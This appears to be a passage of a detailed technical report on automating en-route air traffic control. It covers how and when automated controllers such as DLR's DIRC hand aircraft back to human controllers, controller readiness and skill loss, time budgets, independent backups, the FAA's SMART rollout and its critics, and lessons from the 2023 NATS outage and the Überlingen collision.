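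Four people are too few to establish that the assistant improved performance or that workload stayed the same. If the assistant made no difference, all four would still do better with it by chance one time in 16. A moderate change in workload could also easily go undetected in a sample this small.

EEG assessed all the mental states reliably in real time, and the predictions of workload and fatigue were reasonable. Predictions of stress and vigilance were less accurate and varied too little. This matters for handback because a system due to return control in ten minutes must predict whether the controller will be alert then. The wider evidence on EEG also comes from small groups, such as the 14 Italian controllers, all men, in *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* (2020).

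Bonelli describes no scenario in which the digital assistant failed, so the simulation tested whether adaptive automation helps during normal work. Controllers who felt less stressed with CODA might have been slower to take over if it had failed.

### Training for something that rarely happens

AUTOPACE, an earlier European project, studied how to prepare controllers for highly automated control rooms in about 2050. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, controllers' expectations of the automation could harm their performance. Those who are overconfident in it may relax until they become bored or sleepy. Those who fear that it will fail may become stressed and disoriented, and overreact.

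AUTOPACE used these ideas to build a psychological model and a preliminary list of hazards. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's summary recommends psychological as well as technical training. The recommendation is plausible, but a model and a list of hazards cannot show how much faster a trained controller would take over.

Simulating frequent automation failures during simulator training would make controllers less complacent, but could convince them that the real system is unreliable. They might then check everything it does and lose the benefit of having it. Instructors could reduce this risk by telling controllers how often the real system fails and by mixing failures with long exercises in which nothing goes wrong.

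Simulators can provide practice that real traffic does not. A controller who works 1,000 hours a year with automation that hands back control once every 1,000 hours gets one real handback a year. Two days in a simulator, with five handbacks each day, would provide ten. The exercises should include silent failures, because practice with alarms teaches controllers to respond to a failure but not to notice one when no alarm sounds.

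### Losing the skill to take over

Practice in taking over is not enough if controllers have forgotten how to control a full sector. If software resolved nine conflicts out of ten, a controller who used to resolve 5,000 a year would resolve 500. New controllers would be worse off, because they might never gain the experience that today's controllers bring to the experiments.

Controllers who helped to design CODA raised this concern. The project held three workshops with eight en-route instructors, each with more than 15 years' experience, and some students. The participants wanted to use the assistant only moderately, "for keeping the skills", and to have it introduced gradually, with training. They also refused to spend their time checking its work.

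The controllers' federation IFATCA has long argued that automation should support controllers rather than replace them, but it has still worked with developers. It took part in CODA, reviewed the operating concept and is named as the source of the four controllers in the Madrid simulation. The disagreement is mainly about how much of the work controllers must keep doing to remain able to do all of it.

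Supporters of flight-based automation can reply that controllers would keep the complex flights and so practise the hardest part of the job. This is a good argument for a shared sector, but handling ten difficult flights is different from handling 25 mixed ones, and controllers would lose that practice if the automation later took over the difficult flights too.

Controllers could also keep their skills by working without automation at set times, such as one shift in five. They would handle real traffic and stay in the habit of running a whole sector, but the sector's capacity would have to fall during those shifts. Providers that bought automation because they were short of controllers might find that hard to accept.

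The experiments described here last minutes or hours, so none of them can show how much practice is enough. To find out, researchers would have to follow controllers for years and test their manual control at regular intervals. Providers could begin testing now, before introducing the automation, to get a baseline.

### The controller as part of the domain

An ODD that covers weather, routes and equipment can be fully satisfied while nobody is fit to take over. If the system depends on a controller as its fallback, the controller's readiness belongs on the list of conditions. The requirement is simple to write down:

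$$t_{\text{safe}} \ge t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{act}}$$

The left side is how long the traffic stays separated without further instructions. The target for Mallard's radio check is 900 seconds. Subtracting Diedrich's 287 seconds for a single conflict leaves 613 seconds for understanding the sector and dealing with any other conflicts. An alert controller with ten aircraft might need much less time and a tired one with 25 might need more, but the experiments give no reliable figure for either.

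Conditions that take the automation outside its operational design domain can also make the controller less ready to take over. During a storm, the controller of a shared sector may already be struggling with the manually controlled flights when the automation must return the rest. At night, traffic is light enough for full automation, but the controller is more likely to be sleepy.

The automation therefore has to check that the controller is ready to take over before it accepts traffic and continuously while it is in control. If it checks only when it needs to hand back control, and the controller is not ready, there is nobody to take the aircraft. With earlier checks, it could stop accepting new flights as soon as the controller's readiness falls, while everything else is still working.

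Controllers' readiness can be measured without brain signals. CODA's operating concept, published by SESAR 3 JU, assumes that providers may monitor controllers' mental states in real time, but controllers and their unions could well oppose this. Simpler signs of readiness include hours on duty, time since the last clearance, the number of flights under manual control and how quickly the controller answers routine messages. These are cruder than EEG, but easier to understand and harder to misuse as a judgement of someone's mind.

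The instructors in CODA's workshops preferred a plain fatigue warning to a continuous display, and suggested alerting the supervisor. The supervisor can then send a relief controller or, as the SESAR Joint Undertaking suggests in its description of CODA, split the sector. Both require another controller. A relief controller will be rested but unfamiliar with the traffic, so the provider has to allow time for a briefing.

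This also makes staffing part of the ODD. A provider might want automation at night so that one controller can watch several sectors. If the automation handed back two of those sectors in the same storm, that controller could take over only one. The provider would need either a second controller close enough to arrive while the traffic was still safe, or automation that could keep the other sector safe until a controller was free.

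## How the return of control is designed and timed

DLR has published much more about the handback itself than Mallard's designers have. Its digital controller, DIRC (Digital Interactive Reliable Controller), shares a sector with a human controller, and each flight is under the control of one or the other. The prototype's radar screen shows flights under digital control as triangles and those under human control as squares.

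DIRC came out of LOKI, a DLR project on human-AI cooperation in aviation that was due to run from April 2022 to March 2026. *LOKI* (Bruder, Schulze Kissing and colleagues, 2024) lists the German and Austrian air traffic providers, EASA and IFATCA among the project's partners. Controllers set out their requirements in a first workshop, and the project evaluated DIRC against those requirements in two more.

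### Limits that come early and limits that come late

Diedrich lists the conditions under which DIRC must give up a flight or cannot accept it in the first place.

| Limit | When it becomes known |
|---|---|
| Sector boundary | Before the flight enters |
| Military training area, or airspace below the upper airspace | Before the flight enters |
| No reliable data link | Usually before entry, but a connection can fail at any time |
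| Active short-term conflict alert (STCA) | About 90 to 120 seconds before the predicted loss of separation |
| Alert from the onboard collision avoidance system (TCAS) | Well under a minute before a possible collision |
| Emergency transponder code | After the emergency has begun |

At the sector boundary, the flight passes to the next sector, which is a handover rather than a handback. If a flight would exceed one of the other limits known before entry, the digital controller can refuse it.

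The two alerts and the emergency code are only the latest points for handing back control. A TCAS alert is a particularly bad time to do it, because the controller would become responsible for keeping other traffic away from an aircraft that nobody on the ground can steer.

### Who may start a transfer

*Importance of Delegation and Redelegation in Human-Autonomy-Teamed Air Traffic Control* (Hunger and Theis, 2025) distinguishes four kinds of transfer by who starts them and who controls the aircraft afterward.

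| Transfer | Started by | Aircraft goes to | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Controller | Digital controller | Blocked if the digital controller cannot or may not handle the flight |
| Cancelled delegation | Controller | Controller | Takes effect immediately |
| Handback | Digital controller | Controller | Urgent; must state its cause |
| Request for delegation | Digital controller | Digital controller | Only if the controller agrees |

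The digital controller can therefore hand over a flight on its own authority but can never take one. This rule is sensible because a human controller who doesn't notice losing a flight may still be planning around it.

Hunger and Theis tried out the transfers with seven German and Austrian controllers in autumn 2024. The radar display worked fully, but the digital controller did not, so the researchers allocated the flights in advance. All seven controllers wanted an automatic handback in emergencies and in conflicts that the digital controller was having difficulty solving. Five wanted one for bad weather, and five for conflicts between a human-controlled flight and an automated one. Only two wanted a flight back because it needed coordination with another sector, and only one because its crew had made a request.

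None of the seven participants needed any information before cancelling a delegation. Controllers who take a flight back are already looking at it and know why they want it. When the software hands a flight back, the controller doesn't yet know why, so the software has to show the reason. Some participants noticed a handback only after studying the display closely, and some worried that flights might come back without a clear justification. They wanted the reason to appear in the aircraft's radar label, where they would already be looking.

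They also felt that even two clicks per transfer might be too many. A controller taking 15 flights one at a time would need 30 clicks, with no time to look at the traffic in between.

Six of the seven saw no need for a radio check after a handback, and the seventh was undecided. I am less sure about flights that have been under data link for a long time. Their crews may not have spoken on the radio for 20 minutes, and if a crew has selected the wrong frequency, the controller will find out only when an urgent instruction goes unanswered. A check soon after each flight enters the sector would avoid this problem without slowing the handback.

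### Three situations and eight designs

Diedrich compared eight designs for three situations. In the first, two flights under digital control are in conflict and DIRC cannot separate them. In the second, DIRC loses the module that handles flight levels. In the third, a crew asks for a different flight level, and there is no time pressure.

Seven air traffic researchers judged the designs in a 90-minute workshop in October 2025, and one working controller completed the same questionnaire online. They watched short animations made in PowerPoint, rated each design and ranked the designs within each situation. One researcher left early, and some answers are missing. The scale runs from −3 to +3, and ratings between −0.8 and 0.8 count as neutral.

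| Situation | Design | Ranked first by | Practicality | Interest and novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Five-second warning, then handback when STCA starts | 2 of 8 | 1.00 | −0.16 |
| Conflict | 40-second countdown to handback; controller can take each aircraft sooner | 2 of 8 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Conflict | DIRC proposes a solution and carries it out if the controller agrees | 4 of 8 | 0.13 | 1.34 |
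| Partial failure | All flights come back, each with a number showing how close it is to a conflict | 4 of 7 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Partial failure | Controller handles a flight's level while DIRC handles its route | 1 of 7 | −0.75 | 1.16 |
| Partial failure | Controller takes the flight and DIRC gives advice | 2 of 7 | −0.19 | 0.94 |
| Pilot request | Controller takes the flight and answers by radio | 1 of 6 | 1.54 | 0.88 |
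| Pilot request | Controller approves or rejects the request and DIRC sends the reply | 5 of 6 | 2.04 | 1.54 |

In the conflict results, the design that most participants ranked first scored lowest for practicality. The plain handback scored highest, although five of the eight participants ranked it last. The favourite scored much better on interest and novelty, but those qualities should matter very little when two aircraft are converging.

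It also has a logical problem, which came up in the group discussion. The situation arises because DIRC has found no safe way to separate the aircraft, so it is unclear where the proposed solution comes from. The design makes sense only if DIRC has a solution it is not allowed to use on its own. Participants therefore wanted the display to show whether DIRC has no solution, one that may be unsafe, or one outside its limits.

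Diedrich draws three main conclusions:

- **Both aircraft in a conflict should come back together.** Half the participants said this. It saves a click, and a controller who has only one of the aircraft can solve only half the problem.
- **A countdown helps.** Half found it satisfactory, but two pointed out that zero could mean either the handback or the conflict itself. One objected that an urgent handback should not wait for a countdown at all.
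- **Shared control of one aircraft has no advantage.** Participants found it unclear who was responsible for what, though some thought it could reduce workload if the division was clear.

These conclusions are reasonable, but they rest on very little evidence. The designs for each situation differed in several ways at once, so a preference for one is weak evidence about any particular feature. Half the participants also wanted to see more of the radar picture. None of the participants controlled any traffic, so the study tested whether a handback looked clear, not whether anyone could manage one.

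### The recommended steps

Diedrich combines the best-liked features into a new procedure for each situation. In a conflict, it works like this:

1. DIRC warns the controller with a sound and a change in the radar label. The label names the other aircraft, counts down to their closest approach and shows any solution that the rules and the aircraft's performance allow.
2. The controller accepts the solution, takes both aircraft or finishes more urgent work first.
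3. If the controller accepts, DIRC instructs both crews, later sends them back to their routes and returns to full automation.
4. If neither has happened by the time STCA starts, both aircraft come back without a click. The label turns red, an urgent alarm sounds, and the controller clicks to acknowledge it and instructs the crews by radio.

The fourth step settles a disagreement in the workshop. Six of the eight participants wanted controllers to confirm a handback, while others objected that this would take time and that controllers could not refuse anyway. In the new procedure, control passes without confirmation, and the click shows only that somebody has noticed. The procedure has no step for a controller who never clicks. DIRC could alert the supervisor after a few seconds, and it would need a rule for whether it may still instruct the two aircraft in the meantime.

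After a partial failure, the label also shows how old the failed module's information is. The controller can take over all of DIRC's flights and either switch DIRC off or keep its working modules on for advice. Even if the controller does nothing, the flights return to them within 30 seconds.

When a crew makes a request, DIRC first checks whether it can handle it alone. If it cannot, the controller can refuse, offer an alternative, or take over the flight and talk to the crew. If the controller does not react, the aircraft stays on its existing route, which is harmless as long as that route is safe.

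### A time budget

The averages behind Diedrich's recommended lead time of 287 seconds hide wide variation.

| Step | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Controller notices a conflict warning | 3.1 s | 3.0 s |
| Controller decides (complex decision) | 2–4 s | An estimate, not a measurement |
| Controller instructs a crew to avoid traffic | 10.9 s | 5.9 s |
| Turn becomes visible on the radar screen | 16.7 s | 6.5 s |
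| Change of level becomes visible | 16.7 s | 11.2 s |
| Change of speed becomes visible | 25.5 s | 16.4 s |
| Turn is complete | 69.3 s | 43.5 s |
| Change of level is complete | 176.1 s | 62.3 s |
| Change of speed is complete | 182.3 s | 107.8 s |
| All manoeuvres together | 151.3 s | 98.3 s |

The times for manoeuvres start at the end of the controller's instruction. The decision time is the weakest figure because it comes from a mathematical model published in 1972, and Diedrich uses the lower end of its range. The lead time also includes no time for the controller to understand the traffic. For comparison, the same collection of studies gives an average of 26 seconds for a controller to accept a routine transfer from another sector.

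To convert these seconds to distance, suppose two aircraft are flying towards each other at 480 knots each, so they close at 960 knots, or 16 NM a minute. One is supposed to turn, and the automation, like ARGOS, allows it two minutes to comply.

| Step | Time | Distance closed |
|---|---|---|
| Automation waits for the aircraft to comply | 120 s | 32.0 NM |
| Controller notices the alarm | 3 s | 0.8 NM |
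| Controller works out what is happening (illustration) | 30 s | 8.0 NM |
| Controller decides | 2 s | 0.5 NM |
| Controller instructs a crew by radio | 11 s | 2.9 NM |
| Aircraft completes its turn | 69 s | 18.5 NM |
| **Total** | **235 s** | **62.7 NM** |

With the 5 NM separation minimum included, the aircraft must be about 68 NM apart when the automation sends its original clearance. This estimate is slightly cautious because the aircraft close more slowly once one of them has begun to turn, but a turn that takes one standard deviation longer than average uses up nearly 12 NM more. If the controller used data link instead of the radio and the message took the full 90 seconds, the aircraft would have to start 89 NM apart.

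The two-minute wait for compliance takes up just over half of the time budget, so it is the obvious place to save time. The wait is hard to shorten if the software has no information about the message, because delivery can take 90 seconds and a turn may then take another 30 to appear. But crews acknowledge data-link messages, so the software could start a 30-second clock when the acknowledgement arrives. It could then raise the alarm up to 90 seconds earlier, when the aircraft are still 24 NM further apart.

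Diedrich's conflict procedure can also leave the controller too little time. A controller who is busy with other work may leave the two aircraft with DIRC until STCA starts, 90 to 120 seconds before the predicted loss of separation. By Diedrich's averages, noticing, deciding, speaking and completing the manoeuvre take 167 seconds.

In practice, controllers would have more time than the average of 151 seconds for a manoeuvre suggests, because it includes speed changes and long climbs, which nobody would use to avoid an imminent conflict. With an ordinary turn, the total falls to 85 seconds. That leaves the controller 35 seconds to understand the situation if STCA gives two minutes' warning, but only 5 if it gives 90 seconds. DIRC should therefore remove the waiting option well before the alert begins.

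### Asking before the limit

An automated system that predicts a problem may not need to return control of the aircraft. Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg propose in *Autonomy Degradation Workspace* that the system consult the controller while the system still has a safe solution of its own.

In their example, SAS123 will cross too close behind KLM456. The most efficient solution is a slight right turn, but this takes SAS123 closer to the next sector than the rules allow. A left turn is also safe but longer. The automation cannot negotiate with the next sector, so it prompts the controller for input.

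The automation should ask a question that the controller can answer without taking over the conflict. For example, it can ask whether SAS123 may fly 1.7 NM closer to the next sector than usual, given that there is no conflicting traffic there. Asking "Should I turn SAS123 left or right?" would force the controller to study both flights and work out the consequences.

The automation also has to choose when to ask the controller. It works out the latest time at which an answer would be useful, then subtracts a fixed period for the controller to think. Suppose it needs the answer by 12:10, the controller should have two minutes, and it may ask at most eight minutes ahead. It can then look for a quiet moment between 12:02 and 12:08, using signs such as the controller's eye movements and recent inputs. If there is no quiet moment, it turns flight SAS123 left without asking.

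Where possible, this arrangement is better than a handback, because a missed question adds only a few extra miles. But it requires the automation to always have a safe second choice. Nylin and colleagues restrict it to non-critical situations and leave critical ones to alarms and backup systems. They developed the idea using a scripted traffic scenario and did not test it with controllers.

### Steps between full automation and none

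Airliners offer a model for losing automation gradually. On Airbus aircraft with electronic flight controls, computers check the pilot's inputs and normally prevent dangerous maneuvers, such as banking too steeply. As components fail, the system moves from this "normal law" to an "alternate law" with fewer protections, and then to a "direct law" in which the control surfaces follow the pilot's stick and the autopilot no longer works. A mechanical backup lets the crew keep the aircraft level while the computers restart.

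Diedrich uses three steps for DIRC: full automation, partial automation and manual control. The comparison with Airbus is limited because the same pilot controls an Airbus's pitch and roll, even when they are under different control laws. Diedrich's design for shared control gave a flight's level to a person and its route to a machine, so each needed information about the other's planned actions. This probably explains why participants found the design confusing.

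In SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Automation roadmap*, systems step down from level 4 to level 3 or lower. The controller would then have to start dividing up the traffic just when the situation is getting worse. It would be easier if the system kept its existing flights at first and only stopped accepting new ones.

A reduced mode is useful only if the remaining functions still work. If DIRC loses its connection to aircraft but still has good radar data, it can advise the controller, who gives the instructions by radio. If the radar data are wrong, DIRC's advice will be wrong, and may be worse than no advice because the controller has no time to check it.

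### Who or what can take the aircraft

The controller is not the only possible recipient. Which one is best depends mainly on what has failed.

| Recipient | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Emergencies, unusual requests, a few flights in difficulty | Needs time to understand the traffic |
| Controller with an advisory tool | Lost data link or a failed module, when the remaining data are sound | The controller has to check the advice |
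| Automated tool for free routing | Storms that close fixed routes | Needs a design domain that covers those same storms |
| Independent automated backup | Failure of the main system, or a conflict it has missed | Provides only a few minutes of safety |

Mallard's designers mention handing flights to a free-routing tool instead of the controller. Such a tool could take control of 20 flights at once without having to build up a picture of the traffic. But it would receive them when they are hardest to manage, with aircraft leaving their routes and crews choosing their own way round the weather. Hawk and Falcon, which can both turn aircraft freely, failed on safety even in exercises without storms, so a free-routing tool is not yet a reliable fallback.

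The best-known design for an independent backup is part of NASA's Advanced Airspace Concept. Heinz Erzberger, the engineer who developed the concept, wanted airspace to carry two or three times as much traffic. The main limit was the work of monitoring and separating aircraft, so the concept moves that work to ground computers, which send new flight paths to aircraft by data link.

A second, much simpler program called TSAFE runs separately from the main system and checks for conflicts in roughly the next two or three minutes. If the main system fails or misses a conflict, TSAFE issues a basic turn or change of level, without calculating an efficient route. TCAS remains on board the aircraft as a last resort.

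Engineers can test a simple program that looks two minutes ahead much more thoroughly than one that plans a whole sector for an hour. Simplicity also makes such a backup more convincing than Mallard's own move to a safe level, which the same software has to find after its search has failed. But TSAFE is independent only to the extent that its radar feed and data link are.

### More traffic than one person can take

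A backup matters most if automation lets more flights into a sector than a controller can take back. DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026) reports simulations in which a controller and DIRC together handled up to 25% more traffic than the sector's current maximum. If DIRC failed completely at that traffic level, better displays and training could speed up the takeover but would not reduce the number of aircraft.

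Closing the sector to new traffic helps only gradually. Suppose flights take $T$ minutes to cross and are evenly spread, and that there are $k$ times as many as the controller can handle. If no more enter, the number falls to a manageable level after:

$$t = T\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)$$

With a crossing time of 25 minutes, this takes 5 minutes at 25% above the limit, 12.5 minutes at double the limit and nearly 17 at triple. These are minimum times, because neighbouring sectors cannot stop an aircraft that is about to cross the boundary. Something has to keep the traffic safe in the meantime. A plan that passes Mallard's 15-minute radio check might last long enough at double the limit but not at triple. TSAFE would have to solve one short-term conflict after another.

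One option is to admit no more traffic than a controller could handle alone, which may still preserve some of the gain in capacity. Maastricht limits its airspace over Belgium and Luxembourg to 24 flights at peak and 20 for sustained periods. With automation doing part of the work, it could perhaps keep 24 flights there for hours, because a controller would have to manage that many alone only briefly after a failure. Sustained traffic would rise by 20% without exceeding the existing peak limit, but the controller would still have to be alert and know the traffic.

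In most cases, the automation also need not hand back the whole sector. Diedrich's conflict procedure returns two aircraft and leaves the others with DIRC. De Rooij and colleagues would go further and have the controller always handle some flights, so that part of the traffic stays familiar. Both ideas help with difficult flights, but if the automation itself fails, the controller must take over all of its flights at once.

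Controllers can also get help from adjacent sectors. When a control unit loses all its ground radios, international procedures require it to tell those sectors immediately, and they help to separate its aircraft and hold or reroute flights heading its way. A provider could prepare the same response for an automation failure and rehearse it before allowing any extra traffic. Diedrich leaves open what should happen to a sector's capacity when DIRC fails completely.

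None of these replies removes the need for a backup at double or triple the traffic.

### Giving the aircraft back to the automation

Participants in Diedrich's workshop asked what happens after a controller has solved the conflict, because the original designs did not make this clear. In the revised procedure, DIRC resumes full automation by itself only after carrying out its own proposal, in which case it has never given up the aircraft. If the controller has taken over a flight to answer a crew's request, the controller keeps it until delegating it again.

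Having controllers hand flights back to the automation themselves takes some extra work, but it is much safer than having the automation take flights back unasked. One participant worried that controllers would forget to hand them back. A reminder could help, and six of Hunger and Theis's seven controllers wanted DIRC to request any flight it could handle, but a stream of requests would be distracting in heavy traffic. Six of the seven said they would delegate flights after resolving a conflict, and only one said they would do so because they were overloaded, so the best time for a request is probably just after a conflict is resolved.

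A flight cannot always return to automation as soon as the original problem ends. If a storm has passed but the aircraft is still on a heading, a system that works with fixed lanes cannot manage the flight until it has rejoined its route. The software also needs an up-to-date record of the controller's instructions to the crew. Instructions given by radio may be missing from the system, especially after a busy few minutes, and the automation could then plan for a climb that the controller has already stopped. A controller who delegates a flight should therefore see the clearance the software has on record and be able to correct it.

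Control can switch back and forth repeatedly when conditions hover around a limit. If radar data alternated between 11 and 13 seconds old, a system with a 12-second limit could hand flights back and request them again several times in a few minutes. Veyrié and colleagues use separate limits for handback and re-entry in CODA, along with a minimum wait, which would reduce this switching. The wait should apply only to re-entry, since delaying an urgent handback would leave the controller less time to act.

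Quick switching can be harmless. In de Rooij's simulation, some controllers briefly took flights back to send them on direct routes. They had chosen the moment and knew what they wanted to do, so the switch did not surprise them. The number of handbacks that the automation starts is therefore a more useful warning sign than the total number of transfers.

For some limits, it may not be worth trying to return flights to automation. Suppose the controller takes over flights when a storm is within 10 NM of their route, and automation may resume control when the storm is 20 NM away. A storm moving away at 30 knots needs 20 minutes to move the extra 10 NM, and flights take only 25 minutes to cross the whole sector, so most of the affected flights would leave before they could return to automation. It would be simpler to let the controller keep them and to restart the automation with new arrivals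 once the route is clear.

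## Failures and limits of systems in service

No air traffic system in service separates aircraft by itself, so no handback procedure, including DLR's, has ever run in an operational sector. The nearest evidence comes from failures of ordinary equipment, such as flight-plan software, telephone lines, radar feeds and radios, each of which left people to work with less help than usual.

### What was in operation at the end of 2026

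| System | Status | What it decides by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict detection tools and short-term conflict alert | In service | Nothing; they warn the controller |
| Maastricht's displays of free levels and headings | In service | Nothing; the controller chooses |
| TCAS | In service on board aircraft | A climb or descent in the last minute before a possible collision |
| SMART, the FAA's planning tool | In service across the US since November 2026 | Nothing; it recommends routes and times |
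| ARGOS | In development | Would issue clearances to some or all flights |
| DIRC, Mallard, Hawk and Falcon | Research prototypes | Issue clearances in simulation only |

TCAS is the only system in service here that chooses how an aircraft should avoid another.

### What SMART recommends and who decides

The FAA launched Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART) on 21 September 2026 for flights at the three main Washington-area airports. On 10 November, it announced that it was extending the tool to all 22 of its en-route centres. Air Space Intelligence, a software company, develops SMART as part of a 12-year, $875 million contract.

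SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing. It forecasts where there will be more flights than the airspace or an airport can handle, and recommends other routes or departure times. According to *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* (Pope, 2026), FAA specialists in Washington review the data and send recommendations to the national command center in Warrenton, Virginia, which passes them to the facilities responsible for the airspace. Local managers at those facilities decide whether to act.

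The FAA's undated fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes SMART as a planning layer that works alongside existing systems. Controllers remain responsible for separation.

Accounts differ on whether controllers can reject a recommendation they disagree with. According to Pope, local managers accept or reject it, but local controllers make that choice in an Ars Technica report reposted in Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026). The difference matters if a manager accepts a reroute that sends more flights into a sector whose controller is already struggling.

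The FAA's stated limits on SMART mostly concern its authority. An ODD would also need to state the conditions in which SMART's forecasts are good enough to use. For example, if the staffing data were several hours old, the tool could send traffic to a sector that had since lost a controller. A sensible start would be to set a maximum age for each important data stream and a rule for what planners should do when a stream is missing.

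### Early results and objections

The FAA reported that SMART had helped reroute 180 flights by 10 November, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. Over 50 days, that amounts to 30 hours of flying time saved and between three and four reroutes a day. The averages cover only the rerouted flights, so they do not show whether other flights lost time as a result, and they are not evidence about safety. There were also too few reroutes to show much about how the tool performs on a day of severe storms.

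More than two dozen members of Congress had asked the FAA in October to pause the tool. In their letter (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026), they said they had seen no safety evaluation or test reports. Several of their sources said frontline safety staff had learned of the launch only days in advance or not at all. The lawmakers also warned of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's recommendations, especially when overworked.

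Many of their questions could be asked of any system with an operational design domain (ODD). They asked how SMART performs in severe weather, with degraded data and during an outage. They also asked whether staff could override a recommendation after local leaders had accepted it, how the FAA would record such overrides, and what would count as success in the planned 90-day evaluation.

Ninety days from the launch would have been 20 December, but the FAA extended SMART nationwide on day 50. The FAA did not address the lawmakers' questions about testing and training in its announcement (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*). In September, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy had promised "a slow roll into the airspace" for AI (Ryan, 2026, *Duffy*).

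The FAA generally responds that the tool informs people who still make the decisions. This partly persuaded at least one critic, Representative Don Beyer, who said a conversation with the FAA's administrator had eased some of his worries, according to *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026).

Twenty-four House Democrats wrote again on 24 November. They had still received no substantive evidence that the FAA had validated SMART before extending it, and they asked what would keep air traffic control running if the software failed. They also raised reports of possible retaliation against employees who had questioned the pace of the rollout (Ryan, 2026, *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout*). They asked for a reply by 30 November.

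The letters show only that Congress had not received the evidence. The FAA may well have tested the tool internally. Still, it could easily publish a summary comparing SMART's forecasts with actual traffic, including on days when the forecasts were poor.

### Why advice on congestion has a different domain

The FAA's material on SMART uses "conflict" mainly for clashes between schedules, such as too many flights due at one airport in the same hour. To a controller, a conflict is between two particular aircraft. Software that is good enough to find schedule clashes can still be useless for finding conflicts between aircraft.

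A flight that takes off five minutes later than forecast will be 40 NM behind its predicted position in the cruise. A planner who counts flights per hour can usually ignore that error, but it is eight times the horizontal separation minimum.

| | Advice on congestion | Separating aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| What the software predicts | How many flights will need a sector or runway | Where each aircraft will be |
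| How far ahead | Hours; the FAA also plans to work days, weeks and months ahead | Seconds to about an hour |
| Tolerable error in timing (illustration) | 5–10 minutes | Seconds when aircraft are close |
| Effect of one bad decision | Delay, extra fuel or a busy sector | Possibly a loss of separation |
| If the software stops | Planners use older tools and hold flights on the ground | Someone must take over aircraft in flight |

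The planning horizon in the table comes from *MODERN SKIES* (2026), the FAA's announcement of the contract. SMART works before departure, so if it fails, aircraft can wait safely at the gate while people work out what went wrong, an option that en-route control lacks. Most of SMART's possible failures are therefore much less urgent than a failure of Mallard or ARGOS would be.

The two domains still affect each other, because planners decide how much traffic reaches controllers. The FAA's fact sheet lists more capacity for new airlines and other operators among the benefits. If planners use better forecasts to fill gaps in the schedule, sectors will spend more of the day near their limits, with less spare capacity when radar or radio fails. SMART could equally help to reduce traffic before a storm. Which effect is larger depends on how the FAA uses SMART.

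A good record in advising on congestion would be weak evidence for letting the same software separate aircraft, because the two tasks differ in the data they use, the errors that matter and the time available for recovery.

### A backup with the same fault

On 28 August 2023, a public holiday in the UK, a single flight plan caused NATS's flight plan processing software to stop working. NATS's investigation and an independent review for the Civil Aviation Authority established what happened.

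The flight was going from Los Angeles to Paris and would cross UK airspace. Its plan was valid but contained two waypoints with the same code, DVL, one at Devils Lake in North Dakota and the other at Deauville in northern France. The software had to extract the UK part of the route. When it searched for the point where the aircraft would leave UK airspace, it matched the code to the wrong place and produced a route that made no sense.

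The flight-plan processing system was right not to pass a nonsensical route on to controllers, but it shut itself down instead of setting aside that one plan. The backup took over, received the same plan, ran the same software and shut down too, all in less than 20 seconds.

The system had processed more than 15 million flight plans before then. Its backup would have helped if a disk or power supply had failed, but it could not protect against a software fault because both machines had the same fault.

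Reliability engineers sometimes describe this with a beta factor, the share $\beta$ of failures that affect both machines. If each machine fails with probability $p$ in a given period, the probability of losing both is roughly:

$$P_{\text{both}} \approx \beta p + \left((1-\beta)p\right)^2$$

Suppose each of two machines has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given period. If they fail independently, both fail in the same period once in a million periods. If one failure in ten has a cause that affects both machines, both fail about once in 10,000 periods, which is 100 times as often. Adding a third identical machine would hardly help.

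A backup for an automated controller should use different software, and preferably different data. NASA's TSAFE partly does this, because such a simple program is unlikely to share a planning bug with the main system.

The flight plan also complied with the rules. Nothing had left the ODD, so a boundary monitor would have raised no alarm. A better safeguard would have been to reject that one plan, alert a person and process the rest. Mallard needs the same ability, so that if it cannot interpret one aircraft's route, it hands only that flight back to the human controller.

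### Sixty flight plans an hour

NATS could still enter flight plans by hand, but only at about 60 an hour, compared with several hundred for the automatic system. Controllers had enough stored data for about four hours of flights, and their radar and radio kept working, so aircraft already in the air always had a controller.

At an illustrative rate of 400 plans an hour, 1,600 new plans would arrive in those four hours, and staff could enter 240 of them. They could not have closed that gap by working faster. NATS had to cut traffic to what staff could process, and it did so before the stored data ran out. The disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers.

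Finding the fault was slow. The engineer who could carry out a full restart was on call at home and took about an hour and a half to reach the site. NATS did not ask the software's manufacturer, Frequentis, for help until more than four hours after the failure. The stored data covered much more time than a safe plan for a sector, which may last 15 minutes, but it ran out before the repair was finished.

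A provider should plan for the automation to stay off for the rest of the day rather than assume a quick restart, and should know how much traffic its staff can handle without automation.

### A controller who did not know what was missing

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on the two aircraft. The Zurich control centre was responsible for both.

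The German accident investigation bureau, BFU, found that technicians were upgrading the centre's systems that night. The radar was running in a reduced mode that required 7 NM between aircraft instead of 5. The visual conflict alert was unavailable. The main telephone system was switched off, and the backup line did not work properly.

The instructions for the work described what the technicians would do, but not all the ways it would affect controllers. The controller did not know, among other things, that the screen could no longer display a conflict alert. The screen looks the same when there is no conflict as when the alert is not working.

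One controller was doing the work of two while a colleague rested, as was usual at night. A delayed flight to Friedrichshafen needed attention at a second workstation on a different radio frequency. The controller also lost time trying to telephone the airport about it.

About two minutes before the collision, a controller in Karlsruhe saw a conflict alert for the two aircraft and tried repeatedly to telephone Zurich, but could not get through. The Zurich controller noticed the conflict by eye and, 43 seconds before the collision, told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS instructed the Russian crew to climb and the DHL crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the DHL crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended.

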